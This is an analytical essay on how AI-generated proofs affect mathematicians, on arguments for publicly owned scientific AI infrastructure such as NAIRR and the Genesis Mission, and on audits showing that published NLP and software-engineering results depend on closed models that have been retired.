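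AGMAI based its recommendations on more than 600 survey replies and reported that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them. The survey is better evidence of mathematicians' views than nine people's opinions, but it doesn't establish that most mathematicians agree, because a plurality may be less than half and people with strong feelings are more likely to respond.

### From theorems to understanding

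The argument behind these appeals begins with the claim that a field produces understanding and trained people as well as theorems. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that these used to come together. Somebody who solved a hard problem had usually invented a technique, which other people then worked on, students learned and textbooks covered. Universities and prize committees could encourage all of this by rewarding the solution. Tao expects this to break down when machines pursue only solutions. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

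People can also learn a great deal from a failed attempt. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying at about 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that two positive whole numbers raised to the same power above two never add up to another whole number raised to that power. He began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61 apart. Those gaps differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. Gowers noticed that repeatedly taking differences between *n*th powers always leads to a constant, and that the constant is *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, so 6 for cubes). He didn't prove the theorem, but when he was later taught about differences and polynomials, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

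Suppose a lab releases hundreds of proofs that nobody can explain. Tao describes this as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Somebody still has to verify each proof, write it up clearly, persuade other mathematicians to use it and work it into the standard theory of the subject. Machines can speed up the verification a lot, but people have to do most of the rest, and the profession gives them less credit for it than for finding a proof. An unexplained proof therefore removes the usual reward for working on a problem without creating a comparable one for explaining the answer.

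Students may lose the most. A doctoral student normally starts by understanding and extending someone else's work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) warns that students can now ask AI to do much of this, and may get results without gaining understanding or independence. Weinreich reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career.

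A lab gets publicity for releasing AI-generated papers, but mathematicians have to do the work of understanding them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from its internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted them into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems. If two mathematicians each spent a week on every manuscript, they would need a total of 1,444 weeks, or about 30 years of full-time work. A week is probably too short to understand one properly. Weinreich notes that explaining an entire paper in full detail can take a whole graduate course.

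A lab could pay for those 30 years, as AGMAI recommends, which would answer much of the complaint about cost. It would do less for a student who no longer sees a reason to learn the subject. The case for asking labs to stop altogether therefore depends mainly on the claim about training and motivation, which is also the hardest part to prove.

### Evidence and objections

The best historical evidence is the classification of finite simple groups, which Nguyen used to defend machine-made proofs. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme for the classification in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, about two decades too early. The classification was a huge success, but Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, thinks it also cooled interest in the subject. Most mathematicians moved elsewhere once the famous problem was gone, although rich questions remained. If this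 happened with a proof that people had built up over a decade, a sudden release could do more damage. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, wrote that OpenAI's October announcement claimed every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

Calegari doesn't conclude that labs should stop. He calls OpenAI's papers "atrociously written", but he thinks a field can continue after its central problems are solved, as chemistry did after the periodic table. Mathematicians have much more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies, so he wants them to reward people who look for what the proofs missed. His example is also the history of a single field, based on a number theorist's impression, without figures on how many people left or why.

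Another objection is that AI may learn to explain its own proofs. Tao expects the writing to improve considerably, but he worries that a proof can be too polished. People writing up a hard argument tend to leave signs of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. Weinreich thinks that mathematicians also need to write arguments themselves to understand them fully. He points to the Jacobian conjecture, a century-old claim about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed, which Anthropic's Fable model disproved in three or more dimensions. Tao wrote a "digestion" of the counterexample for his blog, but disclosed that he was reporting thoughts he got from an AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which ensures that the novice won't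 lose both games but doesn't teach them to play chess.

These are good reasons for mathematicians to keep writing and struggling with problems, but weaker reasons for a lab not to publish a proof, because nobody has to read the proof before trying the problem. At 11, Gowers was happily unaware that Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. Professional mathematicians, however, can seldom build a career on proving what is already known.

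Mathematicians could change how they assign credit and evaluate one another. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records the recommendations of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met in October. They recommend moving away from giving most of the credit to whoever proves something first, especially when AI can supply the argument with little work, and crediting people who turn verified machine proofs into readable mathematics. They support partnerships with industry if mathematicians guide them, and want to preserve ways of contributing without AI. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that departments judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examinations than by papers.

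Some mathematicians think these problems started well before AI. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares the use of AI to doping, but first blames her colleagues for their ever-larger prizes and frantic race to publish. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) presents the optimistic view that large-scale AI discovery could improve understanding of a field if mathematicians change how they work and what they reward. This might happen, but departments take years to change their hiring, while a lab can release hundreds of papers in a day.

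The most awkward objection for the medallists is that restraining the labs may not prevent large numbers of AI-generated proofs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that anyone with access to the models can now use them on famous problems, whether or not mathematicians approve. If a lab kept an internal model off open problems and later sold it, customers could produce much the same proofs. Restraint would still help somewhat, because mathematicians would have the same tools as the lab, and the proofs would come from many people, some of whom would understand their subject and remain available to answer questions.

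### The Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) wants mathematicians to withdraw their help. It grew out of Weinreich's essay, which argues for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics and drew about 150 emails from mathematicians in six weeks. In September, AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) announced the organisation and its working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

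AHM's members publicly commit not to give AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts that AI models generated, according to AHM's *Members*. They can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members don't use AI in their research. In early October, 532 of the 808 members belonged to the caucus. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reported that 654 of 1,008 did by 21 October. So about a third of members have kept the option of using AI for things like finding proofs, as long as they write their own papers.

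AHM responded to OpenAI's October release the next day. Its *Statements* calls the release "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. AHM argued that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored the central request of the group from which it claimed legitimacy. AHM had a point, because AGMAI had asked labs to stop only a week earlier. OpenAI could reply that it already had the results when AGMAI made that request, and that AGMAI also wanted prompt release.

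Weinreich's case for refusal rests partly on the influence mathematicians have through their control of journals, departments and prizes. He thinks colleagues who treat AI as inevitable give up that influence. He suggests that departments reserve some posts for people who don't use AI and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. He also opposes AI companies for reasons that have little to do with mathematics, including environmental damage and the danger of AI that people cannot control. Readers who don't share those fears will find his case for a complete break less convincing than his case about understanding.

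A boycott would deprive labs of expert advice and of respected names for their announcements, but it is less clear that it would slow them down. AHM has about one member for every eight people who had signed the medallists' declaration by September, and labs can hire other mathematicians. If only the labs' critics withdraw, the labs will be left with friendlier advisers. Hairer's wish to stay in contact with the labs therefore seems sensible, though it will seem less so if they keep taking only the advice they like.

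### Why Gowers did not sign

Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis and agrees with much of what the medallists wrote, but he disagrees with their statement that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In his view, mathematicians range from those who value understanding mainly as a means of solving problems to those who value problems mainly as a means of understanding. He thinks this variety has been good for the subject. He didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was wrong, and he feared a bitter split in the profession.

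He also disclosed that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, has had early access to some models and uses its Pro models for free, but that OpenAI has never paid him. His own research has suffered from the labs' success. His group in Cambridge tries to teach computers to prove theorems by understanding how people do it, and language models have removed one of the main reasons for that work by proving theorems without that understanding.

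Gowers's dissent weakens the medallists' philosophy more than their complaint. A machine's solution may still be a useful starting point for somebody who mainly wants to understand, but somebody who mainly wants to solve the problem has lost what they were working for. His dissent therefore does little to justify labs carrying on, and within two weeks he was a member of the group that asked them to stop.

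### Medicine and materials

The medallists regard mathematics as an early case of a problem that other sciences and creative professions will face. AHM takes the same view, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. But Nguyen's remark that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury" is much more persuasive about a cancer treatment than about a theorem, because a drug can help a patient even if nobody understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Likewise, an engineer can use a better battery material before physicists have explained it.

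The request to stop is hard to defend in medicine, where people can die because of a delay. A five-year delay to a proof in pure mathematics harms few people. Patients would have good reason to want the model shared, but they would not want it to go unused until it is.

AI labs also can't flood medicine with finished answers the way they can flood mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof in hours, but a proposed drug has to go through years of laboratory work and trials, and somebody has to make a predicted material before anyone can use it. Labs can produce candidates in bulk, but experimental scientists already have a backlog of those. These scientists therefore keep a good deal of control over which ideas go further, at least until labs do more experiments of their own. Labs also have a commercial reason to keep a promising drug secret, which they don't have with a theorem, so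 medical researchers have more reason to worry about what labs withhold.

The argument about training carries over best. When a drug causes an unexpected side effect, or a tumour becomes resistant to it, doctors need people who can work out what went wrong, and those people learned how by working on problems whose answers they didn't know. Tao similarly argues that many applications of mathematics become possible only after people have thoroughly digested the theory. If a field stopped training such people, its members might not notice the loss for years, because the existing experts would still be there.

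AGMAI's principle that labs should pay for understanding also has a natural counterpart. A lab that announced a thousand promising materials would get publicity immediately, but other laboratories would have to find the money to make and test them.

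## The case for public and community-owned scientific AI

Supporters of public ownership think scientists shouldn't depend on a company for anything they can't work without, even if the company currently treats them well. They propose publicly funded computing, open-weight models and platforms that researchers run themselves. In contrast, the mathematicians who object to machine-made theorems mostly assume that companies will own the best models, and argue about what companies should do with them.

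### Why companies underfund basic research

The economic argument comes from the economist Richard Nelson's 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A company pays for research if it expects to earn back more than it spends. But the benefits of basic research often turn up years later, in industries where the sponsor does no business, and nobody can patent a law of nature. Suppose a study costs $10 million and is eventually worth $50 million to the world, but its sponsor can collect only $5 million. The study would leave society $40 million better off, but a company that funded it would lose $5 million. Private sponsors will therefore fund too little basic research, and governments or universities have to make up the difference.

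Nelson expected companies with a wide range of products to fund more basic research, because they have more chances to use an unexpected result. Google is such a company, and it paid for AlphaFold, despite some friction over giving it away.

Nelson also saw a problem with how companies recover the money they spend on research. They usually have to keep a discovery secret or charge for it, and either one wastes some of its value, because other people could use the discovery at almost no extra cost.

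Both points apply well to published results and free databases, but less well to general AI models, because companies can charge for those and investors have funded training on a scale that no science agency has matched. Each answer also uses computing time, so even a public owner couldn't let everyone use a model without limit. Nelson's argument is therefore a stronger case for publicly funding a protein database, or a specialised model in an unprofitable field, than for funding a government version of ChatGPT.

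*Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay by a philanthropy worker writing as republicofscience, also argues that as AI makes hypotheses easier to generate, public money should move from funding ideas to funding the equipment that tests them. A synchrotron or a top-end microscope costs a lot to build and little to share, and no single institution would use it enough to justify buying it. The essay cites research by Boudou and McKeon, who found that extra public computing let researchers take up newer and less popular topics and broaden their projects. This suggests that public infrastructure can change what scientists study.

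Some supporters are more worried about power than about missing investment. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that a company's terms of service can amount to private government. The danger is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. Marciniak asks for enough public research capacity that universities can check companies' claims independently, but doesn't object to large companies as such. Building that capacity would cost much less than replacing the companies' models. Contracts could also deal with secrecy and appeals without a change of owner.

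### The work that grants don't pay for

*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) argues that the main barriers to AI in science are social and institutional. Scientists undervalue people who build datasets. They split their efforts across hundreds of narrow applications, keep data in incompatible formats and give computing time to institutions that already have plenty. In one case the paper cites, a team spent 329.5 hours over six months trying to harmonise nine files from a public archive of cancer images, and found only 41 fields that appeared in three or more of the files.

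AI agents could probably do much of the matching today, but the people who produce the data would still have to agree on a standard and stick to it.

Channing and Ghosh want research communities to own their infrastructure, but acknowledge that this is hard. Infrastructure takes years to build, while funders favour novelty over maintenance. Tenure committees give researchers no credit for a year spent writing documentation, answering questions and correcting old records. Even popular platforms therefore depend on volunteers, or on a funder who may lose interest.

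The paper's best counterexample is the Materials Project, a database of the calculated properties of more than 154,000 materials. The US government has funded it continuously since 2011, and it has more than 600,000 registered users. Its staff made it easy to use, recorded where each number came from and let users influence what the project worked on next. A normal grant would not have covered this work, because very little of it involved inventing anything new.

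Channing and Ghosh work for Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million AI models and half a million datasets for free. They disclose this, but they also present the company's hub as an example of community-owned infrastructure. Users supply the hub's contents, but the company owns it and could start charging for it or sell it. Project Jupyter, which makes the notebook software many scientists use to write code, is a better example because its contributors also govern it. Still, Hugging Face's users can download most of the hub's contents and host them elsewhere.

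### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give researchers free access to computing, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. By comparison, OpenAI's programme for academics aims to offer 200,000 places.

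Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026. The NSF is now making it permanent. In September it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to run an operations centre that will build a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the resources. The award pays for staff and services rather than large new machines.

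The NSF pays for hardware separately. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes support for an initial ten regional computing hubs, at about $10 million each. The largest item is Horizon, a supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin. The university's student newspaper, The Daily Texan (2026), reports that Horizon is the largest academic supercomputer in the country and that the NSF plans to spend nearly half a billion dollars on it.

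NAIRR lends out time on public supercomputers and passes on gifts from companies, but it doesn't train its own general model. It has more than 25 private partners, according to NSF. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at a Californian university, lists credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside the hardware. Teams can run any open-weight model on the hardware, but if they use the credits, they depend on the AI lab as much as a paying customer does.

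Some of the gifts came with conditions. FedScoop reported at the launch that OpenAI would give up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, while Anthropic would provide access for ten researchers working on climate change. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) explains that every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to resources. A donor can reasonably want a say in how people use its gift, but this arrangement means that the companies help allocate resources within the public alternative to them.

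The NSF has also paid for models that outsiders can fully inspect. In August 2025 it and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for science. The NSF's share was $75 million.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes an order for the Department of Energy to build an AI platform on federal supercomputers and data, and the programme aims to double the output of American research within a decade. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives that figure as the total federal commitment, without a breakdown or a spending period. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to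 Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

The Genesis Mission involves both public and private models. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that its first $320 million went largely to national laboratories, some of it to develop scientific AI models. Other agencies plan to use the Department of Energy's supercomputers to train models on rare childhood cancers and veterans' health records. The government can keep these specialised models.

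For general models, the government relies on companies. OpenAI already supplies the national laboratories, and on 8 October it joined ten other companies in pledging $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The pledges total about eight times the $293 million that the department offered research teams in its main funding round. Large teams had to include a company to apply, and companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the first 278 awards.

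Like the labs' free accounts for academics, these credits will run out, and teams that have built on them will find it just as hard to switch. Genesis therefore reduces scientists' dependence on AI labs in fields where the government trains its own models, but probably increases it for everyday coding, reading and analysis.

### Europe and Britain

The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025. Its centrepiece is RAISE, a virtual institute meant to pool computing, data and researchers across Europe. The Commission gave the pilot €107 million and planned to spend another €600 million on researchers' access to computing. Europe already has JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. The EU also supports OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres that is building open language models on a budget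 of about €37 million.

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has gone further with less money. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a general model, in September 2025 and published its weights, training data and methods. Apertus was well behind the best closed models even then, but it shows that public institutions can build a general model without an AI lab.

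Britain has invested in computers and data. Its November 2025 AI for Science Strategy came with up to £137 million in funding. Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips, and the government wants to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. But in December 2025 the government signed an agreement with Google DeepMind that promised British scientists priority access to the company's scientific models. Britain would therefore own the computers but still rely on AI labs for many of the models.

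### What public money can buy

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated early on that the NAIRR pilot's public machines were equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It noted that Meta alone planned to have 350,000 H100s, 70 times as many, by the end of 2024. The pilot set aside roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations of computing for AI projects. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than six times as many, to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

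The funding gap is also large. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. At $2 billion each, the entire federal commitment to Genesis would buy two models and leave $1 billion for all the science. AI labs replace their models every few months, so the government would soon have to pay again. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons, but he concedes that it could not match the largest labs' budgets. He hopes that having less money would push it towards ideas the labs have overlooked, which may happen but is not a plan for keeping up.

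Running a model is much cheaper than training one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the model and leave some room for users' requests. If each chip costs $2 an hour, running one copy around the clock costs about $280,000 a year. In another NAIRR announcement, NSF reported that the cloud company Voltage Park would donate a million H100 hours, enough to run that copy for about seven years. One copy can serve many people at once, though not a whole country, and a large university could afford several.

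Public bodies can also afford to train specialised models, since the computing for AlphaFold 2 cost only about $1 million. Channing and Ghosh suggest working on computational problems that hold back many fields at once. One example is how to quickly solve the equations that govern weather, fusion plasmas and airflow over a wing. An AI lab might never earn much from a fast solver, so Nelson's argument applies here.

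So the realistic proposal is for public bodies to train specialised models themselves and host general ones that companies have released. The value of this proposal depends on how good those general models are. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

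For most scientists, a three-month lag matters very little. They often wait longer for a grant or a referee's report, and a downloaded snapshot has the advantage that its maker can't retire it. The lag matters more in a race to solve a famous problem. Raschka compared models that the public can use, but OpenAI produced its October mathematics with an internal model. Open-weight models therefore trail the labs' best internal models by more than three months, and outsiders can't measure by how much.

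### Objections to relying on open weights

Kimi comes from Moonshot AI and Ergo from Amazon, so a public service built on either would still depend on a company for the next version. Companies release weights when it suits them, often to win developers from a stronger rival, and they can stop. If they did, scientists would keep the models they had downloaded, but the lag would grow from three months to a year and eventually to several years. This dependence is milder than relying on a closed model, which scientists could lose altogether.

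The leading model is Chinese, which also matters. A university that runs Kimi on its own computers doesn't send its data to China, so the usual worry about Chinese apps mostly doesn't apply. But nobody can fully check a large model for hidden behaviour, and a US national laboratory that designs weapons parts is unlikely to use a Chinese company's model whatever the tests show. For these users, the relevant lag is Ergo's six months.

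Most companies that release a model's weights do not release its training data. A chemist cannot tell from the weights alone whether a model can predict new reactions or has only memorised published ones. Apertus and the Allen Institute's models are weaker, but their open training data makes them better scientific instruments. For research on how models work, access to that data can matter more than a higher score. For writing code or searching the literature, most scientists would prefer the stronger model.

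### Objections to relying on governments

Governments have their own interests in what scientists study. In July, the White House announced 18 national challenges for Genesis. Three concern nuclear weapons or nuclear forensics, and none mentions climate change. Anthropic's small gift to NAIRR went to climate researchers. A scientist whose subject is out of favour with the government may well be glad of a company's alternative, so replacing several private suppliers with one public supplier could make things worse.

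Public funding can also disappear. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, said that it needs more money from Congress and a law of its own to survive political changes, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Critics in the same article find the programme's aims hard to reconcile with cuts at federal science agencies. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The US National Institutes of Health supported CASP, the contest where AlphaFold proved itself, from 1994 to 2025, and Channing and Ghosh cite its recent funding problems as a sign of how fragile such projects are.

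Sharing the cost among several funders would help with both problems. The Protein Data Bank has lasted for 55 years partly because partner institutions in the United States, Europe and Japan each run their own site and raise their own money, so no single government can close it or decide what goes in. Several countries could easily store copies of an open-weight model, since the file is only about a terabyte, but getting them to pay for its successor would be much harder.

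## How much published research already rests on a few companies' models

The case for public ownership is stronger if published results already depend on companies' models. Nobody has measured this for science as a whole. The most thorough count covers natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers from 2018 to 2026 and checked which of the closed ones were still available.

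### How the audit worked

Dong and colleagues downloaded the papers from the ACL Anthology, an open archive of the field's conferences, journals and workshops, as it stood on 24 June 2026. They gave the text of each paper, without its bibliography, to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. They asked it to list every model that the paper's authors had run themselves, even if only for comparison, with a short quotation containing the model's name, and to leave out models that the paper merely cited. This produced 689,588 mentions. They then merged different spellings of the same name and sorted the models into closed models, open-weight models and older language models such as BERT.

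To check the extraction, they compared all 425 models that Gemma had listed for 100 papers, drawn from different periods and venues, with the papers by hand. Of these, 94.6% were correct. They also repeated the extraction with Qwen, another open-weight model, and the two sets of results agreed 96.7% of the time. These are good scores, but the hand check covered only models that Gemma had listed, so it couldn't measure how many Gemma had missed.

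The researchers next collected release, deprecation and shutdown dates from the official pages of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used the dates for the exact snapshot if a paper named one, and the dates for the model family if it named only a family, such as "GPT-4". They couldn't date bare product names such as "ChatGPT". Finally, they classified each version by its status on 24 June 2026.

Their main findings have several different denominators:

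| Finding | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Papers since 2023 that use a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | 47.8% | 42,019 papers since 2023 |
| Closed-model papers that use an OpenAI model | 19,619 (95%) | 20,575 closed-model papers since 2018 |
| Closed-model papers that use at least one deprecated version | 14,723 (71.6%) | 20,575 |
| Closed-model papers that use at least one version already shut down | 7,067 (34.3%) | 20,575 |
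| Closed-model papers that have lost every such model they used | 1,348 (6.6%) | 20,575 |
| Mentions of closed models that give an exact snapshot | 7,909 (14%) | 56,359 mentions |

### How to read the figures

A third of these papers use a model that no longer runs, but that figure overstates the damage because a paper that lost one of its ten models counts the same as a paper that lost its only one. The 1,348 papers that have lost every closed model they used, about one in 15, are a better measure of serious damage. Some of these papers may also use open-weight models, which appear in 53.6% of papers since 2023, and anyone can still repeat that part of the work.

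Dong and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because they left out every model name they couldn't match to a shutdown date. But assigning one date to a whole model family can also make the estimates too high. OpenAI scheduled one snapshot of GPT-4o for shutdown in October 2026 and two others for January 2027, and a paper that says only "GPT-4o" could have used any of the three. Reporting the exact snapshot would remove this ambiguity, and the researchers propose a checklist for more exact reporting.

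The June figures are also out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and several other models. GPT-4 appears in 6,513 papers, more than any other closed model in the audit, so the share of papers with a missing model is probably well above a third by now. OpenAI announced most of these shutdowns on 22 April, which probably explains much of another finding, that the number of papers using deprecated models nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. One company's decision can therefore change the status of thousands of papers in a day.

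Researchers who use open-weight models also rely on a few companies. Meta's models appear in about two-thirds (15,126) of the 22,883 papers that use an open-weight model. But Meta can't switch off a copy that somebody has downloaded.

Dependence on closed models can come with wider access. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly the use of each type of model is spread across institutions, on a scale from 0 (equal use) to nearly 1 (almost all use at a single institution). In 2026 closed models scored about 0.82, while open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.90. A likely reason is that a small department can pay a few dollars to query a closed model but may not have the hardware to run a large open-weight one.

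### What researchers lose in a shutdown

Suppose a team of political scientists used GPT-4 to label 50,000 speeches as hostile or friendly. After OpenAI retires GPT-4, they still have the speeches, the labels and their code. Anyone who doubts the labels can read a few hundred speeches and check. But nobody can rerun the labelling, or reword the prompt slightly to see whether the finding holds. The team also can't label next year's speeches with the same model. If they switch to a newer one and hostility seems to rise, they won't easily know whether politicians became more hostile or the new model labels speeches differently.

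Other results depend much less on a model staying available. A mathematical proof remains valid whether or not the model that found it still runs, as does a drug candidate's test result once a laboratory has produced it. Studies of a model's own behaviour suffer most when the model is withdrawn, because nobody can examine it any more. A paper on GPT-4's errors then becomes a historical record that readers have to take on trust, unless its authors saved the model's answers.

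In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's developer forum asked for archived outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI had shut down two years earlier, and by mid-November nobody had replied.

Dong and colleagues use "reproducibility" to mean re-running the original experiment, and they don't ask whether the papers' conclusions are true. For a general claim, such as that language models can translate computer code, a test on a current model may be more useful than repeating the experiment on an old one. But if the new test gives a different result, nobody can tell without the old model whether the original result was wrong or the two models differ.

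### An attempt to re-run published studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat experiments from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. They began with 85 papers that used large language models, 69 of which used OpenAI's. Only 18 of those 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of the 18 ran. They partly reproduced the results of two of these five papers and could not reproduce those of the other three.

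Of the 85 studies Angermeir's team examined, 16 didn't use OpenAI's models, and the team never managed to run most of the other 69. Dong and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing that researchers could fully reproduce none of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models.

Retired models were a smaller obstacle than missing code or data. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had gaps that made them unusable. Among the 18 more promising ones, six had missing files, six had problems with software versions and five relied on retired models. Universities and journals could fix most of these problems without help from AI labs, but only the company that retired a closed model can bring it back. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, found similar problems with broken code, poor version records and reliance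 on proprietary services, with modest improvement in recent years.

One study reported that language models translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly. When Angermeir's team repeated the experiment 15 times, the average was about 52%. The original paper had named the model only as "GPT-4", so the team had to guess which snapshot to use. The gap may be due to a different snapshot or to differences in the rest of the software.

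Another paper had proposed a better way to prompt models to summarize code. Most of its experiments used a model that OpenAI had withdrawn by the time of the re-run. On the one model still available, the new method remained slightly ahead of the standard one for Java but fell behind it for Python and PHP, so the re-run and the original paper support different choices of method.

For at least four of the five studies, Angermeir's team did its re-runs on model snapshots that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so nobody outside the company can now repeat those re-runs either.

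### How far one field stands for science

Language-processing researchers are an extreme case. Many of them study the models themselves, so they have to use the newest and most famous ones, which tend to be closed. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of their result. They didn't record what each paper used its models for, so their figures don't distinguish papers that test GPT-4 from papers that use it as an instrument to study something else. Software engineering researchers often test models too, so Angermeir's study doesn't solve this problem.

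The broadest evidence from other fields suggests much less dependence, at least until recently. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines more than half a million papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. It estimates that 1.5% of all scientific publications in 2024 used or adapted one. The share was 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science, but only 4.3% in engineering, the next highest field. Of the models that scientists adopted since 2019, 78% were open-weight. If the other 22% were closed and the same split applied in 2024, only about one scientific paper in 300 would have used a closed model as part of its method.

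That is a rough figure and probably too low for today. Use of closed models grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24% for open-weight models, although it started from very little. Trišović and colleagues could also count only uses that a paper cites, so they would miss a physicist who asked ChatGPT to write analysis code and didn't mention it. Nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey used some form of AI every day, so dependence is far greater in daily work than in published methods.

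How much a field relies on a few companies' models also depends on the kind of data it works with. Models that analyse images made up 62% of all use in the study by Trišović and colleagues, and biologists and chemists mostly used models built for biology. Language models were the most used type only in linguistics, psychology and economics, where much of the evidence is text. Psychologists and economists are therefore the most likely to have the same problem next. Unlike many language-processing researchers, they mostly use the models as research tools.

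Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that universities find it increasingly hard to question, reproduce or contest the proprietary systems that research relies on. Evidence from the computing fields supports this claim, but nobody has checked it in most other fields.

### Models that researchers abandon anyway

Labs are only one reason old models fall out of use. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter with each later release year. At that rate, if a model released one year lasted four years, a model released the next year would last about three.

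Scientists dropped open-weight models about as quickly as closed ones from the same year, although nobody forced them to. Most of the turnover therefore seems to come from researchers wanting better models or referees expecting them. Labs could reasonably say that they retire models most scientists have already stopped using, but this doesn't help the minority who still need an old model to check or extend earlier work.

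The exact rate of decline is less certain than the direction. Models released in 2023 had only three yearly totals each by the end of 2025, which are very few points for fitting a curve, though the trend remained when Trišović left out the models with the shortest records. She also used GPT-4.1 mini to decide which papers had really adopted a model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, and nobody will be able to repeat that step exactly afterward. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by running Gemma on their own machines.

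### What it costs to leave

Fast turnover suggests that many researchers aren't locked in, but the cost of switching providers varies a lot. If switching would cost a group S dollars and its project has T years left, its provider can charge up to about S/T dollars a year more than an equally good rival without giving the group a financial reason to leave.

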